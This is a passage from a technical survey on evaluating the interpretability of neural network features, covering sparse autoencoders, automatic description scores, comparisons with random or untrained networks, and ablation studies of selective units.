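The feature itself has not changed, but its first score combined its usual level with the luck of one draw, and a feature is much more likely to reach the top of a long list if that luck was good. On the second draw, its luck is as likely to be bad as good. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also raises low scores, so we would expect a feature that first scored 0.50 to score about 0.62 on the second draw.

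The formula assumes that both draws have the same mean and spread and that luck in one is unrelated to luck in the other. It also assumes that the expected second score rises in a straight line with the first, as it does when usual levels and luck both follow a bell curve. This can only be approximately right for a score that cannot exceed 1. Simulation scores badly violate the assumption of equal means, because their mean changed so much between draws.

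The 0.95 is only an illustration, because a score that high would be extremely rare with the spread of scores seen on Pythia. With a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.055, the best of 239 features would score about 0.77 at first and about 0.65 on a retest. The best of a million would score about 0.89 at first and about 0.67 on a retest, so a wider search raises the top score much more than it improves the feature found.

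Researchers can avoid this problem by using half of the passages to choose a clear feature for a figure, then reporting its score and examples from the other half. The second score is fair however selective the choice was, provided that they keep the feature even if it scores poorly. If they replace it because of that score, they are selecting on the second half too. Both halves should also cover the whole activation range.

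More testing also improves the choice of features. If luck is independent between draws, averaging five detection scores per feature would raise the reliability from 0.18 to about 0.52, and averaging 14 would raise it to about 0.75.

### Agreement with human judgment

Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether scores were repeatable. Even a perfectly repeatable score could measure the wrong thing, so evidence that scores track what people find clear has to come from elsewhere.

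Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These moderate correlations are good enough to separate clear features from hopeless ones, but not to rank features that are close together. The two annotators in *From Input to Output* agreed more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.865, though they were judging a different kind of description.

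A language model can also stand in for a person on the simpler task of judging whether texts match a description. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave three graduate students descriptions of 100 features and had them choose which of three sets of texts matched each description. A statistical test, with an allowance of 0.15 in the model's favor, supported replacing any of the three students with a language model. The test covered only this step of the pipeline.

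Low scores can also be wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found high-scoring features that failed to fire on new texts of the same kind, but it also shows eight random features that fired reliably on new texts and scored 0.6 or less. Most of these eight looked interpretable to the researchers. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a detection score of 0.6 that makes a model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Discarding every feature below a threshold will therefore lose some that a person could understand.

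A score can also depend on how researchers build the test. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The incorrectly marked passages had 3.6 marks on average, and the correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule that counted marks, and was given the number in the incorrect passages, scored 0.969 without using the description, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. A version of the rule without that information scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

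The judges were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the passages so that both kinds had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that any published ranking of SAEs or features was wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weaker evidence for a description than it sounds, because a rule that ignores the description can do better. SAEs trained on networks with random parameters raise a similar doubt, because they score close to SAEs from trained networks.

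A direct way to check whether an automatic score depends on the description is to give the judge the wrong descriptions. Chen cut new passages at random places, which removed the clues to where the feature fired most strongly. On 49 features, a commercial model called Jev then had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The gap between these scores is better evidence that an automatic score can depend on the description than the first score alone.

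### Scoring without a description

A feature can score badly because its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this by leaving the description out. In their main test, a person or a language model sees five passages and tries to pick out the intruder, the one passage where the feature doesn't fire. The feature fires at a similar strength in the other four. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

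The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% when the other passages came from the top tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Both researchers know SAEs well, so other readers may score lower.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. That is higher than any correlation between automatic scores and human ratings in the earlier work, partly because here the person and the model did the same task. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, agreed with people far less.

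Paulo and Belrose also compared their human results with the older scores. The human results had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing but only 0.48 with detection, although van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable of their four scores. The fuzzing result also suggests that larger tests help. A score with a reliability of 0.35 would be expected to have a correlation of at most about 0.59 (√0.35) with an independent measure, which is well below 0.77. Paulo and Belrose used 100 prompts per feature, compared with 20 passages in van der Ben and colleagues' detection test, and this probably made their fuzzing scores more reliable.

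Their second method needs little enough compute to use on very large SAEs. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the score measures whether passages that activate the feature are more similar to each other than to other passages. The correlation with human results rose from 0.42 to 0.78 after they trained the small model on about 300 features with high fuzzing and detection scores. Because of that training, the method may favor some of the same kinds of features as those older scores.

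Scoring without a description still has problems. The intruder test highlights the tokens where the feature fired in four passages, and random tokens in the fifth, where it didn't fire. The pattern of highlights could sometimes reveal the intruder, as the number of marks did in fuzzing, and Paulo and Belrose did not test a rule that uses only the highlights. A high score also doesn't confirm any particular label, because people might easily see that four passages belong together and still give the feature the wrong name.

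## Comparing with random directions and untrained networks

A figure full of clear units is weak evidence about what a trained network has learned if the same search would find units that look just as clear in a network that had learned nothing. This holds even if researchers sampled and scored the units carefully. To test whether the search would give similar results without learning, they need a baseline, a comparison case in which the property they claim should be absent.

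In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose parameters are all random. Several measures of the network's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews appeared to track whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations with some success.

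Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations. The classifier's result is harder to dismiss, because even a random, untrained network passes on some information about the words it receives. Many of the results below depend on this fact.

### Random directions and rotated layers

The earliest comparison used random directions in a trained network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units and those that most strongly activated random directions, which are random mixtures of all the units in the layer. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results looked similar for AlexNet with photographs. They concluded that single units have no special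 status and that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole.

They printed only a few rows of images and judged them by eye. But the annotators in the BERT study later found patterns about equally often for neurons and for random directions, so the observation was probably sound. It casts doubt only on the idea that the units are the natural place to look for what the network learned. It doesn't mean the network had learned nothing, since a random direction in a trained network still mixes things the network learned.

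Zhou and colleagues tested that idea with a stricter measure. If any direction is as good as any other, they reasoned, then replacing all the units with random directions should leave the number of recognizable concepts about the same. If training lines concepts up with individual units, the number should fall. They took the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, in a version of the network trained to recognize places, and applied a random rotation:

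r = Q f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of 256 activations, Q is the rotation, and r is a new list in which every entry mixes all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and compute exactly what it did before. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the layers above, and accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

After a full rotation, the number of different concepts that matched at least one entry fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. The count also fell in ten repeats on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. So the units in this layer matched more different concepts than random directions did, although the network could do its job equally well without this property.

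These two results conflict less than they seem to, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images, while Network Dissection measures overlap with a concept across a whole dataset. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a rotated direction looked like a very consistent set of heads. Across the dataset, however, the direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did, which readers could not have seen from top images alone.

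Neurons don't have this advantage everywhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) examined the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The individual numbers in this total were no more interpretable than random directions, according to automatic scores. The results probably differ because AlexNet sets each neuron's negative values to zero separately, which gives individual neurons a distinct role, while no such step acts on each number in the residual stream. SAE features scored higher than the baselines, even when the test used only randomly chosen text.

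### Untrained networks

Comparing a feature with random directions can't show whether it comes from training or from the text itself. If a word appears often enough, some direction may respond to it in any network that processes the word. To tell these possibilities apart, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer language model, which kept the same numbers but removed the arrangement that training had produced.

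An SAE trained on the shuffled network found many features that each fire on a single token, such as "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or of LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the team could not find a sensible interpretation for them. The team concluded that training adds structure beyond the statistics of the tokens. They published the features for others to inspect, but they gave no count of each kind and did no blind rating, so the conclusion depends on their judgment.

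They also gave an argument that does not need an untrained network. SAE training uses only the activations in one layer, not what the network does with them afterwards. So if a feature fires on Arabic and also makes Arabic more likely to come next, the second fact can't be a by-product of how the SAE sorted the text. Given descriptions of when features fire, Claude could tell the tokens a feature promotes from random tokens with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

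Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that reads proteins as sequences of amino acids, much as a language model reads tokens. They compared the features with 433 concepts from a database of protein annotations, such as binding sites. A feature matched a concept if, on two separate sets of proteins, it scored well on a measure combining how often the concept was present when the feature fired and how much of the concept the feature covered.

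In the trained model, up to 2,548 of the 10,420 features in a layer matched a concept, compared with at most 46 of the 320 neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched a biological concept, but hundreds matched a single type of amino acid. Amino acids are this model's tokens, so its features matched single tokens after shuffling, as the language model's did. This result is also more reliable because experts had already written the annotations for other purposes.

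Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) then reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
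- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the lists of numbers that stand for each token when it enters the network)
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and then took the fuzzing test, which involves judging whether marked tokens fit the description. Across layers and model sizes, the untrained and randomized models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. In the largest model, the trained version's scores appeared to get worse in later layers.

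The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A later version was titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which moves the criticism from SAEs to the scores. The later version states that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that a high average score is not enough to show this.

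### Why both results can be right

Researchers who replied to the first version in an online forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, made much the same distinction. One pointed out that features that fire on a single token are the easiest to describe and predict, and that all three sample features they found for the random network in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Another offered to bet strongly that features from random networks would be of much lower quality, and also called the paper a valid contribution because it covered far more layers than the earlier test.

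An average score can hide the difference between a trained and an untrained network. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 70% of the untrained network's features respond to single tokens and score 0.95, while the rest are arbitrary and score 0.60. In the trained network, only 20% respond to single tokens, also scoring 0.95, and the rest score 0.82 because they respond to more abstract properties that are harder to put into words. Both networks average about 0.85. Bricken and colleagues set the single-token features aside and judged the rest, whereas in an automatic average, a detector of the word "file" counts as a complete success.

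Heap and colleagues measured part of this difference. For each feature, they calculated how its total activation was divided among different tokens in its top examples, then took the entropy:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomized models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

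Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its features fired on unrelated tokens. A feature therefore needs both a good score and high entropy before it looks like something a trained network might have learned. Even then, its top examples might share only a topic that makes certain words likely.

Heap and colleagues also suggest why random networks give an SAE anything to find. Suppose that a token's activations are a sum of a few items from a long list, x = Dz, where z says which items are present and is mostly zeros, and the columns of D are their directions. A layer of random weights W turns this into:

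Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few items are present, so an SAE can still pick them out. Real layers also include steps other than simple multiplication. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, small random networks with such steps seemed to preserve or even strengthen this structure. Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their main result this explains.

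The noise control fits this explanation. Its layers had been fully trained, but words no longer had consistent vectors, and the scores fell. Much of the average score may come from words having similar vectors each time they enter the network.

### SAEs with random parts

The network can also stay as it is while researchers randomize the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. An SAE learns when each feature fires, fᵢ(x), and which direction it adds to the reconstruction, dᵢ. They built three restricted versions:

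- **Fixed directions:** every dᵢ keeps its random starting value, and the SAE learns only when to fire.
- **Nearly fixed directions:** every dᵢ can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Fixed firing patterns:** the direction that each feature responds to stays random, and the SAE learns only the threshold for firing and dᵢ.

In the paper's main comparison, the restricted SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Probing uses the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing swaps feature values between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". An edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

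The headline takes the best restricted version for each test, however, and the best version was not always the same one. These are the results for one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where "variance explained" is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
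| Nearly fixed directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed firing patterns | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing would therefore score about 0.50, and the SAE with fixed directions scored only slightly higher. In layer 19, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the close match there shows only that the edits hardly worked. Across the layers and models, with three training runs each, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on probing.

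Directions that are "nearly fixed" also have more freedom than the phrase suggests. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point. They are right that such an SAE can't contain the exact feature, but its directions can get much closer to the feature than random directions typically are.

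They also tried tighter limits. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 when they raised the required similarity to 0.9, and to 0.68 at 0.95. With no movement at all, it was 0.55 or 0.56, depending on how they drew the random directions. So even a small amount of learning in the directions improved editing noticeably. Probing scores showed no such trend and stayed between 0.64 and 0.69. Probing picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, so it is likely to find a fairly good match even if the directions are untrained.

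The interpretability result needs a similar qualification. A feature's description is about when it fires, and an SAE with nearly fixed directions can still learn this. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the firing patterns instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that the SAE learned when its features should fire, but poor evidence that dᵢ is a direction the network uses. Anyone who wants to change a model's behavior through its features needs the second claim to be true.

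### Data with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data with known features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct number to use at a time, then checked how many true features had a close counterpart among the SAE's features.

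When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. One type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered just 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

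A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right parts. The test can't show what share of features SAEs miss in real language models, because that depends on how many features those models have and how often the features occur together, which the artificial data left out. TopK's success on the artificial data also didn't extend to Gemma's activations, where its restricted versions came about as close to the fully trained one as they did for the other types. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

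### Tests that random features fail

If the usual tests can't separate trained features from random ones, researchers need tests that can. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) includes one. Its method matches related items in knowledge graphs, program code and formal mathematics by comparing which SAE features they activate, giving more weight to rare features. To check whether any large set of rarely firing directions would work, the study repeated the task with a random set that had about the same average number of active features, 123 compared with 128.

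Before running this comparison, the researchers wrote down that they would keep the paper's title if the SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 results, and change their account of the method if the random set was about as good on 8 or more. They kept the title and concluded that the learned features were responsible for the result. The two sets were imperfectly matched, which may explain some of the random set's disadvantage. The random set had a median of only 50 active features, and 11% of its features never fired on a calibration sample.

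Random directions also help researchers judge whether features recur when they retrain an SAE. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every measure of stability with the value that random directions would give. When the researchers trained with little computing power, reconstruction could seem to have stopped improving while the stability of directions across runs was still within 1.5% of the random value. In that case, the features shown in a figure might have no counterparts in the next run.

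The same check supports an earlier result by Paulo and Belrose, who counted features as shared between SAEs only if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Among about 32,000 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the closest match to any one direction would typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.15, so chance can't explain the shared features.

### Which baseline suits which claim

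Each comparison removes something different, so a result can pass one and fail another.

| Claim | Suitable baseline | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons are the natural units of a layer | Random directions, or a random rotation of the same layer | Whether the concepts come from training |
| The network learned this feature | The same search in a network with shuffled weights | Whether the network uses the feature |
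| The layers add something to what the embeddings contain | Random layers with the trained embeddings kept | Which layer adds it |
| The SAE found directions that belong to the network | An SAE with fixed random directions, on the same trained network | Whether people can interpret them |
| The feature recurs in other SAEs | Random sets of directions of the same size | What the feature means |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomizing a single block of layers, or using copies of the network saved partway through training. The saved copies would help show when a feature appears.

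A baseline for a figure has to repeat the selection of examples as well as the method. If the figure shows the eight clearest of 30,000 features, the baseline should be the eight clearest of 30,000 from a shuffled network, chosen by someone who doesn't know which network is which. A random sample from the shuffled network would make the trained one look better than it should. The eight clearest features from a shuffled language model would probably all be single-token features and look very tidy, so a figure about what training contributes should show features that depend on more than one word.

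One shuffled network also doesn't show how much the baseline varies. If researchers score n shuffled networks and k of them do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1). To reach the usual 5% threshold, they need at least 19 shuffled networks, all of which do worse than the trained one. For SAEs, that means 19 more training runs, which is feasible for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

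## Checking whether interpretable units account for what the network does

Even if a fair sample shows that most of a layer's units are clean, those units may contribute little to the network's performance. Suppose 90 of a layer's 100 units are clean. If removing all 90 lowers the network's accuracy by 5 points and removing the other ten lowers it by 50, then someone who understands only the clean units understands very little of what the layer does. Researchers can't detect this by counting clean units, so they usually use ablation, which means switching a unit off, typically by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring how much performance drops.

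### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether image networks depend most on the units that look clearest. They measured how clearly a unit responds to a single class of image by its selectivity:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and μ₂ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

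They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, selective units again mattered no more than others.

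Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, and suggested that such units might even harm performance. The conclusion follows from their results, but the suggestion needs more evidence, because a unit that a network can do without isn't necessarily harmful. They also caution that they measured selectivity for classes, not for simpler properties of an image. A curve detector would score low on class selectivity even if it responded only to curves, because curves appear in photographs of many classes.

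Average accuracy can also hide a large effect on a few classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet that recognizes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop on the class it affected most.

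Some of the loss in the worst-affected class will be due to chance, because that class is picked from 365, with only 200 test images each. But chance should produce gains about as large as the losses, and Zhou and colleagues saw only slight gains. The damaged classes also matched what the units respond to: removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Removing a selective unit can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the network's overall accuracy.

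### Units that duplicate or depend on each other

Removing one unit at a time gives misleading results if several units carry the same information. If two neurons always have the same activation, a network may still work after losing either one but fail after losing both. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found such duplication and gave it as a reason networks withstand damage. Selectivity can also mislead, because a unit may matter only in combination with another. If the correct class depends on whether exactly one of two neurons fires, neither neuron may reveal anything about the class by itself, yet the network needs both.

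Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore removed neurons in growing groups, starting with either the most or the least selective. They used small networks and averaged the results over 35 to 50 training runs. When they ranked all of a network's neurons together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had also found. Within a single layer, however, removing the most selective neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones.

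The two rankings differ because later layers tend to have both more selective neurons and more duplication. Ranking all the network's neurons together puts those from early layers near the bottom, although every later layer depends on them. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Some layers had extensive duplication. In one layer of 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify images, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

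Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at layers separately and found no positive relationship. Batch normalization, a training technique that rescales activations, may explain the difference. Morcos and colleagues used it in their larger networks, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

Small groups of neurons can also be very important in language models. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the neurons in translation models by how closely each matched a neuron in a separately trained model. Removing the top 50, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 points for the bottom 50.

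This is good evidence that some neurons matter far more than others, but the ranking was based on whether neurons recur, not on whether they have a clear meaning. When Dalvi and colleagues removed neurons in order of how well they indicated parts of speech, translation suffered less than when they started from the top of the first ranking. It still suffered more than when they started from the bottom, but removing those neurons does almost nothing, so random neurons would have been a fairer baseline.

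The same study suggests that single clean neurons cover some concepts much better than others. A couple of neurons held most of the information about months, while several dozen shared the information about nouns. The ten words that most strongly activated one neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential". A figure made up of such neurons would overrepresent small, closed categories and show little about how the network handles nouns.

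### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever reported that a language model trained on about 86 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that predicted whether a review was positive or negative. This "sentiment neuron" became a popular example of an interpretable unit. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested how much it contributes. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from the model's neurons, then retrained it once without the sentiment neuron and once with only that neuron.

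| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The sentiment neuron does very well on its own, but removing it makes the classifier only slightly worse. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random groups of 100 neurons, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford data. The comparison favors the groups, since each classifier had 100 inputs instead of one, but it shows that plenty of information about sentiment lies elsewhere in the network.

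These results don't show whether the language model uses the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the input of a separate classifier, which could learn to rely on other neurons instead. Finding out what the neuron does for the model would have required switching it off inside the model and measuring how the model's predictions changed.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a unit that it had during training. It can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

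loss = usual error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalizes selective units and a positive α rewards them. In ResNet18, trained on a small version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty cut average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty that cut selectivity to 0.12 left accuracy about the same as with no penalty, and accuracy fell when selectivity went below about 0.10. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and a strong reward lowered ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

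The penalty might only shift selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations they could find. The selectivity of these combinations fell too, except in the last two layers, where it stayed about the same.

So image networks can perform well with much less class selectivity than they usually learn. An ordinary network may still use its selective units, since training with the penalty produces a different network. The bed unit is evidence that ordinary networks do use some of them.

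### What "79% of the loss" means

For SAEs, the usual measure of how much the features account for is loss recovered. The loss is the network's average error when it predicts the next token. Researchers measure it with the layer intact (L), with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's activations (L_SAE), and with the activations set to zero (L_zero):

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) ÷ (L_zero − L)

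The score is the damage the SAE prevents divided by the damage from losing the layer completely. An SAE that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explains.

Bricken and colleagues report that the SAE's reconstruction avoids 79% of the increase in loss caused by setting the layer's activations to zero. For example, if the loss were 3.00 with the layer intact and 4.00 with the activations at zero, it would be 3.21 with the reconstruction, so 0.21 of the 1.00 increase (21%) would remain.

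The percentage depends on what replaces the layer. If fixing every activation at its average raised the loss only to 3.50, the same SAE would recover 58% of the damage (0.29 ÷ 0.50). But averages can also do more damage than zeros, as they did in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues.

An SAE that scores 79% may have found far fewer than 79% of the features. The loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare feature barely affects it even if it matters a lot when it fires. If a missing feature would fire on one token in 100,000 and its absence adds 2 to the loss there, the average rises by only 0.00002. In the example above, it would take 10,500 such features to make up the missing 0.21, more than twice the 4,096 in the SAE.

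Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of this kind, in which each further improvement takes more features than the last. Their largest SAE fits this, since it had 32 times as many features and still left 5.5% of the loss unrecovered. But an SAE can also lose accuracy by reconstructing common features imprecisely, so we can't tell from the 21% alone how many features are missing.

### What SAEs leave out

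Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures for dark matter measure different things and can't be compared directly. Some give the share of variation in the activations that the SAE misses, and others give the share of a traced computation that passes through the SAE's errors.

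Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) probably miss some kinds of features more than others. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically, for a simplified model, that an SAE shrinks features that overlap with many others and can lose some of them entirely. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, most types recovered mainly the common features. If real networks are similar, SAEs overrepresent common and easily separated features, and so will a random sample of an SAE's features.

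Researchers can test whether the part of the activations an SAE misses, its error, has structure by trying to predict it from the original activations with a linear formula, which would not work if the error were pure noise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier research in which much of the error was predictable in this way.

SAEs that miss a lot can still be useful for some tasks. The two conference papers that van der Ben and colleagues cite found that SAEs had no consistent advantage over simpler methods on practical tasks. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends using them for exploration instead. A researcher who is exploring can learn from the features an SAE finds even if it misses others, but someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behavior also needs to know about the features it misses.

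### Replacing features with their descriptions

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a version of the stricter test that Bricken and colleagues had proposed but not run. They fed one layer of Pythia-160M with activations predicted from written descriptions. They used a transcoder, which is like an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. It had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token.

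Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3 8B each feature's description and a passage of text, and had it predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the feature should fire on the last token. For 10,000 passages, this took about 327 million predictions. They then adjusted the predictions so that each feature fired about as often and as strongly as it really does. With these predictions in place of the real activations, the network still did about as badly as when they replaced the layer's output with zeros. Its loss matched that of a version of Pythia from 10% to 15% of the way through training. Without the adjustment, the network did far worse.

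False alarms caused most of the trouble. When a feature was inactive, the predictions correctly ruled it out about 80% of the time on average. With 32,768 features, that means about 6,500 false alarms per token, compared with 32 features that actually fire. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would produce about 330 false alarms per token.

Replacing randomly chosen features did more damage than replacing the features with the best-scoring descriptions, so testing only the best-scoring ones would have made the descriptions look better than they typically are.

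This experiment covered one layer of a small model, and a more capable model than Llama 3 8B might make better predictions from the same descriptions. The rewritten network also did better than the zeroed one when Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions using the real distribution of activations. So the descriptions carry some information, but here they were far from a working substitute for the layer.

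### When the most important features are the wrong ones

Ranking features by the damage from removing them and showing the top few could screen out clean but unimportant examples, but it can also select features that rarely recur in other SAEs. In November 2026, Delisle and Tan reported training several SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and taking the 50 features whose removal did the most damage. On average, 47 of the 50 had no counterpart in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They found the same pattern in four other models, including Qwen-2.5-7B.

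The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that appear in a few places and affect the model's attention. They are so large that up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activations lies along a single direction. The SAEs kept only the 64 strongest features for each token, and they often rebuilt this direction from several features that each pointed partly along it and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts canceled out. Many different sets of features could rebuild the direction this way, so each SAE learned a different set.

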